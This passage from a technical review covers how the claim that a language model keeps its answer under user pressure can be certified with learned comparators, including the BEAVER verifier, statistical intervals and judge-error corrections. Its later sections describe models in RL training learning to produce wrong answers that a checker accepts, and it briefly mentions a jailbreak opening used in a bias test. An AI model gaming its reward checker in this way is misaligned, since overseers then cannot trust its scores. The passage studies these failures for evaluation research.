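Outsiders also can't easily verify that two models are separate. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

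These figures come from tests of knowledge, and comparing two texts takes less knowledge than answering a question. A comparator can detect that 1914 and 1915 differ without information about when Martha died. The shared errors that matter are mistakes about which things are the same. If a model wrongly treats two drug names as one drug, it may recommend the first to one user and the second to another, and a comparator that makes the same mistake will accept the pair. A comparator trained on other data might reject it, but most language models learn from much the same public text, so truly different data are scarce. Separate training also doesn't prevent errors specific to the comparator, such as a bad tolerance rule.

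### Public reference networks

Xie and colleagues also suggest that researchers could share specification networks in public repositories, and that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could issue official ones. Xie's team published the networks from its own experiments.

This would let everyone who reads a certificate know which comparator it refers to and run it themselves. People with no stake in the certified model could look for pairs on which the comparator fails and publish them as a warning to others. Evidence for the bridging premise would build up over years, instead of coming from one team's few hundred pairs.

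But if a shared comparator misses a kind of change, so does every certificate that relies on it, and developers can train their models against that fixed comparator. Each repair produces a new network, so the old proofs no longer apply and must be redone. An official comparator would also compare everyone's answers at the same level of detail, although the right level depends on the question. A regulator could issue several comparators or require the question as an input, but each version would need its own testing.

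In some fields the reference doesn't have to be a neural network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin et al., 2024) derives specifications from the conventional algorithms that neural networks have replaced, for example in internet congestion control. Those algorithms may be slower or less effective, but engineers have long experience with them. For deciding whether two free-text answers are the same, the only such predecessors are string comparison and symbolic checkers for mathematics.

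### Comparators narrow enough to check

The remaining reply is to give the comparator a task small enough for people to check thoroughly. Suppose it only has to decide whether two answers, each a year from 1 to 2026, name the same year. There are about 4.1 million ordered pairs, and a program can run the comparator on all of them and check each verdict. If every verdict is right, the bridging premise is proven for this comparator.

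Complete checking is also unnecessary, because it requires an independent source of right verdicts, and the tester could use that source as the comparator instead.

Between the two extremes, a tester can prove part of the premise, such as the rule that the comparator never returns "same" when the two answers contain different years. That condition can be stated formally, so a solver could in principle check the rule for a small comparator. Adding a program that compares the years and overrules the network gives the same protection without a proof. The network then only has to judge what rules can't express, such as doubt or flattery, and the tester can focus the evidence for the premise on those judgments. Narrowing the premise is therefore the most useful of the three replies, but it leaves the network with the hardest part of the comparison, where people disagree most about the right verdict.

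*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an image classifier relies on sensible features, using rules such as "if the classifier predicts truck, the picture must show wheels more strongly than ears". It measures wheels and ears with CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The paper tests statistically whether CLIP's scores match what people would call wheels and ears, but its proofs take the scores as given, so even on this fairly narrow task they don't establish that match.

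### Text between the networks

Nobody can yet carry out the proof with a real language model and a real comparator. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, f and g take the same picture as input, and the rule relates their outputs. A comparator for free text has to take as input the text the model generates, which the model produces by selecting one token at a time.

A solver can represent each choice, but every choice leads to a different continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers. The faster methods, which track a range of values for each neuron, work poorly here. Suppose the ranges for "1914" and "1915" overlap, so that the model might write either. The method then passes on a range that contains both tokens' vectors and all the values between them, which belong to no token. Later steps widen the range further. After a few tokens, the comparator's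 possible outputs will include both "same" and "different", and the proof fails even if the model would never write 1915.

The other obstacle is the size of the formula. For two ten-token answers, it must encode twenty runs of the language model, plus the comparator. Even small language models have billions of parameters, whereas Xie and colleagues' largest network has 17,000 weights. If the comparator splits text into different tokens from the model, the formula must also encode the program that converts one set of tokens into the other.

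Exact match avoids these choices because every token of the required reply is known in advance. A learned comparator accepts many different strings, so no single required reply can be specified in advance.

Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map from an image classifier's internal vectors to those of CLIP's image network and ran their proofs on the mapped vectors, because reasoning about both networks together would have taken too much computation. A similar method might work for language models by comparing internal vectors before the model writes anything. But the map is an approximation, so the proof would also depend on its accuracy, and the result would concern the model's internal state, not the reply the user reads.

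If the set of prompts is small and the model always picks the most likely token, a tester doesn't need a solver. For 50 user opinions about the pigeon, they can run the model 51 times and the comparator 50 times. This covers every case, apart from rounding differences between runs, and one person can read all the replies.

### Bounding all the replies to one prompt

Most deployed models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even one prompt has an enormous number of possible replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that computes, for a single prompt, lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's reply passes a given test. The bounds are certain, with no sampling error.

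BEAVER builds a tree of partial replies. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and the probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities along its branch. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text and either extends it by one token in every possible way or, if it is complete, applies the test to accept or reject it. The total probability of the accepted replies is a lower bound on the probability that a reply passes the test, and 1 minus the total probability of the rejected replies is an upper bound. Both bounds are valid at every step, so the user can stop at any time.

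The test, which the paper calls an oracle, can be any deterministic procedure that reads only the complete reply. This includes string matching, a program that scans code, a trained classifier and a language model judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text. A comparator qualifies if the tester fixes one of the two answers. Suppose the model's reply to the plain pigeon question is "1914", and BEAVER explores the replies to a user who suggests 1915:

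| Reply | Probability | Comparator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "1914" | 0.50 | same |
| "September 1914" | 0.15 | same |
| "1915" | 0.20 | different |
| everything not yet explored | 0.15 | none |

The model keeps its answer with a probability between 65% and 80%. If the comparator wrongly accepts "1915", the bounds become 85% and 100%. These bounds are still correct for the comparator's verdicts, but the true probability is outside them.

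Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to the oracle. They argue that benchmarks rely on the same oracles, so if these are unreliable, all benchmarking is too. That is a fair point, but readers expect some error in a benchmark score, whereas they may well take a "sound" bound at face value.

The BEAVER paper tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The oracles checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. The toxicity oracle was a trained classifier called Detoxify. Most prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as safe if the lower bound reached 90% and as risky if the upper bound fell below 90%. On toxicity, BEAVER certified between 0 and 142 of the 300 prompts as safe, depending on the model. On insecure code, 120 to 161 prompts remained undecided.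 Checking one prompt on these two tasks took about two minutes.

The undecided cases matter for a sameness rule because a well-behaved model can be certified only if the lower bound is close to 1. BEAVER then has to resolve nearly all the probability, which is harder when a model spreads it over many wordings of the same answer. Wadhwa and colleagues capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens and treated a reply that reached the cap as complete. That is enough for a date, but a reply that opens with a sentence or two of flattery may reach the cap before it names a year.

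A comparator also can't use one of BEAVER's shortcuts, which is to abandon a branch as soon as a partial reply fails. That works for oracles where a failed reply can never recover, such as one that checks for leaked addresses. With a comparator, later text can reverse the result. "1915 is a common guess" looks like a changed answer until the sentence continues "but the bird died in 1914", so the comparator has to wait for the full reply.

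Fixing one answer also ignores the randomness in the reply to the plain question. A tester could explore both prompts and run the comparator on every pair of replies found. If BEAVER has resolved shares m₁ and m₂ of the two probabilities, and the accepted pairs have a total probability L, then

$$L \;\le\; \Pr(\text{same}) \;\le\; L + 1 - m_1m_2.$$

With 85% resolved on each side, the gap between the bounds is about 28 points, and with 95% it is about 10. Each prompt would have to be explored more thoroughly than when one answer is fixed.

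When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning is far too long to explore, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts and bounded the final answer separately for each text. Each bound is certain for its reasoning text, but how often such texts occur is again an estimate from samples. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it to check most commercial models, and the published guarantees cover only temperature 1.

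*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that gives half of this guarantee. It computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, using the model's internal features to decide which branches to explore first. Applied to sameness, such a bound could show that a model changes its answer at least a certain share of the time, but it could not certify that the model keeps its answer.

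BEAVER is one way to avoid the bridging premise for short answers, because it lists the replies it finds with their exact probabilities. In the pigeon example, three replies account for 85% of the probability, and a person can judge them without a comparator. For 300 prompts with 20 likely replies each, a person would have to read 6,000 short texts, which would take about two working days at ten seconds each.

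## Statistical certificates that rest on a fallible comparator

Sampling works on models of any size, because a tester only has to send prompts and check the replies. A statistical certificate can also tolerate a fallible comparator better than a proof can. A proof needs the bridging premise to hold without exception, whereas a tester estimating how often a model changes its answer can account for the comparator's error rates. The tester has to measure those rates on pairs that resemble the ones under test.

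### A certificate for two prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues show what such a certificate looks like in Lumos, their programming language for stating and checking requirements on language models. The example is counterfactual bias: a model's reply should not change in meaning when only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, changes in the prompt. The program works as follows:

1. Build a random opening. It starts from a jailbreak, a text written to make a model ignore its safety training, and inserts helper lines such as "Never censor your replies" at random between the jailbreak's instructions.
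2. Put this opening in front of two prompts that ask the model to complete a sentence, one about a male engineer and one about a female engineer.
3. Pass both replies to a judge, which returns 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 if they do not.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of 1s.

Only the opening varies between rounds, so the certificate covers only one sentence about engineers under one family of jailbreaks. The judge narrows the claim further. In the earlier work that the program reproduces, the judge was a small classifier of "regard", which rates how favourably a text portrays a person. Two replies that give the man and the woman different but equally flattering careers would probably count as the same.

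The interval is valid only if the rounds are independent and identically distributed. Lumos therefore requires a judge that keeps no memory between rounds and behaves the same way throughout. A frozen classifier meets this requirement, but a model on a company's server does not if the company updates it during the test.

### What the interval bounds

A Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. Suppose the judge returns 1 in k of N rounds. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which a count of k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

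$$\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p_{\text{low}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{N-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p_{\text{high}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{N-i}=0.025.$$

These are exact binomial probabilities, so the guarantee holds for small samples and for very rare events. If k is 0, the lower end is 0, and if k is N, the upper end is 1.

Both equations use only the judge's verdicts, not the meaning of the replies. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that certificates are "inherently sensitive" to the judge's accuracy, but they treat improving judges as a separate research problem. A tester can't interpret the interval without considering the judge's accuracy.

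A certificate also depends on how the model generates its replies. Chaudhary and colleagues certified how often two small models avoid leaking an email address. With one ordinary reply per prompt, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models. With BEAVER, the verifier that bounds the probability of all replies to a prompt, the bounds averaged 39% to 90% for one model and 52% to 76% for the other. They attribute the gap to the ordinary settings for choosing tokens, which favour some replies over others. A certificate based on sampled replies should state those settings.

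### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let θ be the share of pairs that truly differ, u the comparator's sensitivity and v its specificity. The comparator flags a pair, meaning that it returns "different", in two cases: it catches a real difference, or it wrongly flags a matching pair. The share of flagged pairs is therefore

$$p = \theta u + (1-\theta)(1-v).$$

GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 96.8% and specificity of 87.1% can again serve as an example, although they come from review comments and a judge of chatbot replies would have different rates. If 2% of pairs truly differ, a comparator with these rates flags about 145 of every 1,000 pairs, 19 correctly and 126 falsely, so p is about 14.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 145 flags runs from about 12.4% to 16.8%, far above the true 2%.

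Solving the equation for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-(1-v)}{u+v-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the figures above, it gives (0.145 − 0.129)/0.84, or about 2%. The denominator must be positive, which holds for any comparator that flags differing pairs more often than matching ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the two kinds of error push the raw rate in opposite directions and cancel at only one value of θ. For the GPT-5.4 figures that value is about 80%, so the judge overstates the rate of change for any model that changes its answer less often than that.

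The corrected estimate is much less certain than the raw one. If the judge happened to flag 130 pairs instead of 145, the estimate would fall to 0.2%, and with 160 flags it would rise to 3.7%, although counts this far apart are ordinary sampling variation. The error rates are estimates as well. If people labelled m_d differing and m_s matching pairs to measure them, and the judge then ran on n new pairs, the standard error of θ is approximately

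$$\frac{1}{u+v-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{m_d}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{v(1-v)}{m_s}}.$$

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with small adjustments for small samples. For 145 flags in 1,000 pairs, and error rates measured on 94 differing and 70 matching comment pairs, the interval runs from 0% to about 10%. Over 90% of the variance comes from the last term, because 70 matching pairs are too few to estimate the specificity precisely. They also derive how to divide a labelling budget between the two kinds of pair, which in this example means labelling about 11 matching pairs for every differing one.

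In their simulations with a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, the interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, corrected intervals for the win rates of six models contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But these intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to certify that a model rarely changes its answer.

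### An upper bound from sensitivity alone

A certificate against sycophancy needs only an upper limit on how often the answer changes. Wrong flags can only raise p, so dropping them from the equation leaves p ≥ θu, and therefore

$$\theta \le \frac{p}{u}.$$

The bound holds whatever the specificity is. It is most useful with a strict comparator and a well-behaved model, when there are few flags or none. With no flags in 1,000 pairs, the one-sided 95% limit on p is the value at which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 0.3%. The limit on the true rate then depends on the sensitivity:

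| Sensitivity | Largest true rate consistent with no flags in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| 96.8% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| unknown | no limit |

The last row follows because a comparator that calls every pair "same" also produces no flags. If the comparator is untested, finding no flags is therefore not evidence that the model is consistent.

A measured sensitivity is itself uncertain, so a careful tester splits the permitted 5% risk of error between the sensitivity and the flagged share. With 2.5% for each, the limit on the flagged share rises to 0.37%. GPT-5.4's sensitivity could be as low as 91%, so the limit on the true rate becomes 0.4%. With 145 flags, the same split gives a limit above 15%, which is valid but useless.

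### Testing against a stated limit

A regulator or a company might want a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the model changes its answer in fewer than 5% of pairs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for such decisions called noisy hypothesis testing. The procedure assumes that the model fails, and certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption.

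Let α be the permitted rate of change. The first step translates it into the rate at which the judge would flag pairs from a model exactly at the limit:

$$\alpha' = (1-v) + (u+v-1)\,\alpha.$$

For the GPT-5.4 figures and α = 5%, α′ is about 17.1%. The second step subtracts a safety margin that covers the randomness in the judged sample and in the estimated error rates. For a 5% risk of a wrong certificate, the margin is

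$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\alpha^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{m_d}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{v(1-v)}{m_s}}.$$

The model passes if the share of pairs the judge flags is below α′ minus this margin. With 1,000 judged pairs and the 164 labelled comments, the margin is 6.6 points and the pass mark is 10.5%. But this judge wrongly flags about 12.9% of matching pairs, so even a model that never changed its answer would usually fail. With 1,000 labelled matching pairs and 10,000 judged pairs, the pass mark rises to 15.3%, and a model with a true rate of 2% passes about three times in four.

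The same 1,000 labels would work better without the judge. If people labelled 1,000 random pairs from the model and the tester applied an ordinary test, the model would pass nearly every time. Feng and colleagues derive an exact condition for when the judge improves on human labels alone, and the GPT-5.4 figures are far from meeting it at these rates. In their experiments with toxic comments and unsafe replies, the judge did help when it was accurate. In their simulations, however, they set the permitted failure rate at 25%, where a moderate number of wrong flags matters less.

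Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control the risk of a wrong certificate for finite samples. Their theorem gives a weaker guarantee, bounding that risk by the chosen 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. They say that the normal approximation behind it can lose precision when failures are rare or calibration sets are extremely small, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases. Failures are rare in almost any sameness test worth certifying. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and to measure its error rates.

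### Using the judge to stretch human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines human and judge verdicts without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the pairs, and the judge labels all of them. The tester takes the share of all pairs that the judge flagged and subtracts the amount by which the judge's flagged share exceeds people's on the sample.

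Suppose the judge flags 14.5% of 1,000 new pairs as different. On a separate random sample of 200 pairs, it flags 29, but people find only 4 real differences. Subtracting the excess of 25 in 200, or 12.5 points, from 14.5% gives an estimate of 2% real differences. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is right on average for any sample sizes. A single estimate can still be far off, and in this example the 95% margin is about 5 points either way.

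A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts. If ȳ is the share of labelled pairs that people call different, p̂ the judge's flagged share on the new pairs, and p̂_lab its flagged share on the labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}}).$$

With λ = 0, the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1, the formula reduces to the plain version. The value that minimises the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's, and is about 0.13 for the GPT-5.4 figures.

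The variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper give the number of pairs people must label to estimate a true rate of 2% to within one percentage point, if the judge can label unlimited pairs. The last column adds a hypothetical stricter standard for wrong flags, with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

| Method | Labels needed with the GPT-5.4 figures | Labels needed with 99.5% specificity |
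|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 750 | 750 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6,000 | 320 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 4,300 | 265 |
| PPI++ | 670 | 225 |

With a judge of 87.1% specificity, the best method saves only about a tenth of the labels, and the other two need several times as many as human labeling alone. With a judge of 99.5% specificity, every method saves more than half, even though that judge misses more real differences. The smallest figures are optimistic, because a random sample of 225 pairs would contain only four or five that differ, too few for the normal approximation.

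Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be in large samples. To save more labels, a tester has to stop choosing pairs at random, because 98 of every 100 random pairs match. People could instead read only the pairs the judge flags as different. In the running example, they would read 145 pairs and confirm about 19. Confirmed pairs include no false differents, so their share of all pairs is θu, and dividing that by the sensitivity u gives θ. The one-sided upper limit for 19 in 1,000 is about 2.8%, and dividing it by the sensitivity of 96.8% gives 2.9%. This takes a fifth of the labels that people working alone would need, but the result depends entirely on a sensitivity measured elsewhere.

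### Whether error rates carry over

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the share of differing pairs changes between the labelled pairs and the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. Prediction-powered estimates can become inaccurate, because they subtract the judge's average excess, which depends on that share. On the 164 review comments, GPT-5.4 flagged 100 pairs as different and 94 truly differed, an excess of 3.7 percentage points. Subtracting that from 14.5% gives 10.8% instead of 2%. Prediction-powered methods therefore need labelled pairs from the same population as the test.

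The Rogan–Gladen correction requires stable error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether they are. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows how often one judge, Mistral Large, was right.

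| Subject | Right answers accepted, Gemma 3 | Right answers accepted, Qwen 2.5 | Wrong answers rejected, Gemma 3 | Wrong answers rejected, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 94.7% | 50.9% | 56.9% |
| Biology | 74.6% | 98.8% | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Law | 86.2% | 84.2% | 27.9% | 34.2% |
| Engineering | 70.5% | 65.0% | 63.7% | 79.6% |

The rates vary with the subject and the model that wrote the answer. In biology, the judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three quarters of Gemma's, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

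Judge errors can reverse a comparison between two models. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any Gemma lead. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

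Fiedler proposes measuring Youden's J, u + v − 1, separately for each model before reusing error rates across models. A clear difference in J rules out sharing, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the difference was within chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points when the two models were almost equal. The check also requires labels for every model, which removes much of the labeling that sharing was meant to save.

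Fiedler's judges had a harder task than comparing two answers, because they had no reference answer, so a sameness judge should be more stable. Small shifts still matter. If a tester measures the error rates on old replies and applies them to a new model, the estimate of θ is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta u-(1-\theta)\,\Delta v}{u+v-1},$$

where Δu and Δv are the changes in sensitivity and specificity and the denominator uses the old rates. With a true rate of 2%, a drop of three points in specificity adds 3.5 points, so the tester reports 5.5%. The same drop in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. Specificity is also the rate more likely to move, as it did for the Hugging Face checker when the models that wrote the answers improved.

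Having people read the flagged pairs avoids this problem, since they discard any wrongly flagged as different. The remaining risk is a fall in the judge's sensitivity. If it dropped from 97% to 70% on the new model's replies, 19 confirmed changes in 1,000 would mean a true rate of 2.7% instead of 2%. To detect such a drop, people have to label some pairs that the judge called the same.

### A baseline from harmless edits

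Suppose a tester has corrected for the judge's errors and finds that replacing "male" with "female" changes the model's answer in 12% of pairs. Gender may not have caused those changes, because language models also react to edits that carry no information, such as the paraphrases Faghih and colleagues tried. If replacing "I love my work" with "I enjoy my work" changes the answer in 11% of pairs, gender accounts for about one percentage point.

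Repeating the same prompt, the control suggested earlier for name-swap tests, measures only the randomness in generation and the judge's mistakes. Making a harmless edit also measures how strongly the model reacts to any change in wording. For the pigeon question, the tester could compare the answers given to users who add "I think it was 1915" with those given to users who add "I read about it at school". The specification then limits the difference between θ₁, the rate at which answers change after the edit under test, and θ₀, the rate at which they change after the harmless edit.

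This comparison also removes part of the judge's error. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the false differents cancel:

$$p_1-p_0=(u+v-1)(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

The judge then shrinks the difference but can't create one or reverse its sign. The assumption is more plausible here than in Fiedler's comparison, because one model wrote all the replies. It can still fail if the edit leaves traces in the replies, so the tester should replace words such as "his" and "her" before judging, as with the names in a name-swap test.

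Labeling work shifts from people to computers. With the GPT-5.4 figures, measuring the difference to within one point takes about 13,500 pairs in each group, but people only have to label enough of them to check the judge in both groups.

The choice of harmless edit can decide the result. A one-word swap needs a one-word control, because a rewritten paragraph would change more answers, raise the baseline and hide real bias. A control that is too slight, such as an extra space, would lower the baseline and exaggerate bias. The tester should therefore choose the edits before seeing any replies. The certificate should also give the rate of changed answers after each edit, because a model that changes its answer in 30% of cases after either one would pass despite being unreliable.

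## Why average accuracy does not protect against search and training

To estimate the error rates behind a statistical certificate, the tester draws prompts at random, and people label some of the resulting answer pairs, chosen without regard to the comparator's verdicts. These rates are a poor guide to pairs that somebody kept because the comparator accepted them.

### Searching for a pair that passes

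Suppose a comparator returns "same" for 1% of the pairs that truly differ. Someone who wants a changed answer to pass can try one differing pair after another. If the comparator's errors are independent and p is its false same rate, the chance of at least one false same in n tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For p = 1% and n = 500 this is 99.3%. A better comparator only makes the search longer:

| False same rate | 10 tries | 500 tries | 10,000 tries |
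|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

The search keeps only pairs of differing answers that the comparator wrongly judges to be the same, so the comparator's error rate on those pairs is 100%, even though it is still 1% on ordinary differing pairs.

Real comparators' errors are not independent. If a comparator always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest, 500 tries on one randomly chosen question have only a 1% chance of finding a failure, while one try on each of 500 questions has a 99.3% chance. Anyone who finds such a question can reuse it. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though part of this may only reflect that some questions are harder.

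Developers can run such a search without meaning to. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all of which change their answers too often, and plans to release whichever version passes a test. If the test has a 5% risk of wrongly certifying each version, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

A claim about a distribution of prompts can still be true despite a few bad pairs, because one failure in 10,000 hardly changes a rate. But one bad pair disproves a claim about every input, and people who want to disprove it do not choose their prompts at random.

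### Training as a search

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

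Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake. That answer gets a push of about +2.6, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.4 each. A rare false same therefore has a large effect when it occurs. If the checker instead rejects the only right answer among eight, all the rewards and pushes are 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

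When training rewards a model for giving the same answer, a grader that mistakes two different answers for the same one rewards the model for changing its answer. If the grader instead treats two equivalent answers as different, it punishes harmless variety in wording, so the model drifts towards stock phrases and its replies become duller but not less truthful.

Training can hide faults even if it never exploits the comparator. Suppose a model changes its answer on 300 of 10,000 prompt pairs and the comparator catches 297 of them. If training fixes those 297, the model changes its answer on only 3 pairs, a hundredfold improvement, and the comparator flags none of them. Its sensitivity to this model's changes has fallen from 99% to zero, and a claim that the model never changes its answer would be false. Proofs also lose one of their advantages, because random errors rarely hide every changed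 answer in a set, but this training leaves only the changes that the comparator misses.

### Gains from fewer checker errors

Two experiments from 2025 measured how a better checker affects training. Xu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 hard mathematics problems whose right answers rule-based checking had sometimes rejected. In one arm, the rule-based Prime Verifier alone set the rewards. In the other, the small network TinyV also reviewed every answer the rules had rejected. Early in training, the rules found no right answer among the model's eight answers for about half the questions, while larger language models that reviewed the answers found none for 35% of the questions.

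| Model | Test | Rules alone | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | average of three other tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | average of three other tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Across the four tests, the average rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for the first model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the second. Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because the answers are hard to check. On the other tests, the first model hardly improved. The second model's scores on one of them, MATH, are hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that this model can complete 54.6% of the MATH problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that it had seen them before.

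Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests when rules alone judged its answers during training, and 57.3% when an ordinary language model of 1.5 billion parameters reviewed the answers the rules rejected. The review added 25.7% to training time. On general science questions, where rules reject more correct answers, the gap widened to 3.6 points.

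They then fine-tuned the reviewing model to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recovered 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were correct, up from 68%. Training against the fine-tuned checker went worse. The best version of the trained model averaged 55.6%, and after about 450 steps the reward rose sharply while the share of right answers fell steeply, because the model had found wrong answers that the checker accepted. On a second set of mathematics problems, using the fine-tuned checker lowered the result from 58.7% to 55.5%.

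The original checker caused no such collapse, but when Huang and colleagues tested it directly with wrong answers designed to deceive a checker, it accepted many of them. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find these flaws. A stronger model might find them.

### Errors that training tolerates and errors it exploits

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review explains why a more accurate checker can give a worse result. They argue that the outcome depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can learn to cause those errors.

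Random errors mostly slow learning down. Write u for the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects and v for the share of right answers that it accepts, and let r\* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

$$(1-u) + (u+v-1)\,r^*.$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the true signal multiplied by u + v − 1, the same factor that shrinks differences in a statistical certificate. The model learns more slowly when this factor is 0.85, learns nothing when it is 0, and learns to prefer wrong answers when it is negative.

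Models can tolerate a lot of such noise. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a programming task with the factor held at 0.3, a model reached 14.6% when the noise was mostly false acceptances and 16.0% when it was mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

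An error tied to some feature of the answer is far more dangerous than a random one, because the model can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which researchers planted such errors in a checker. One flaw cut the share of right answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another held it at 64.3%. A third, which worked only half the time, did no lasting harm because the model gained too little from it. Flaws that nobody planted have had similar effects. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs against a language model judge collapsed.

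A judge that applies the 1% tolerance rule to years has this kind of flaw. Its average accuracy barely drops if few questions ask for a year, but it would reward a model every time the model went along with a user's slightly wrong date.

A checker's measured accuracy can also fall without any exploitation, because a better model makes subtler mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Those figures come from fixed sets of answers, and nobody has yet measured this decline directly during training. The rest of the evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

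### Rewarding agreement without a reference

In the experiments above, somebody had written a reference answer or a set of tests in advance. A rule that only compares two replies has neither. If a model were trained on the passenger pigeon question directly from a relational specification, as Pres and colleagues propose, with nothing else in the reward, it could succeed by telling every user 1915 or by giving a reply so vague that no opinion could change it. The comparator would correctly return "same" in both cases.

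The closest tested case to training on a sameness rule is rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small sets of questions but eventually fails on large ones. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Outside checks prevented this. Correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. A developer who trains on a sameness rule therefore also needs some reward for correct answers.

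### Judges that share the model's mistakes

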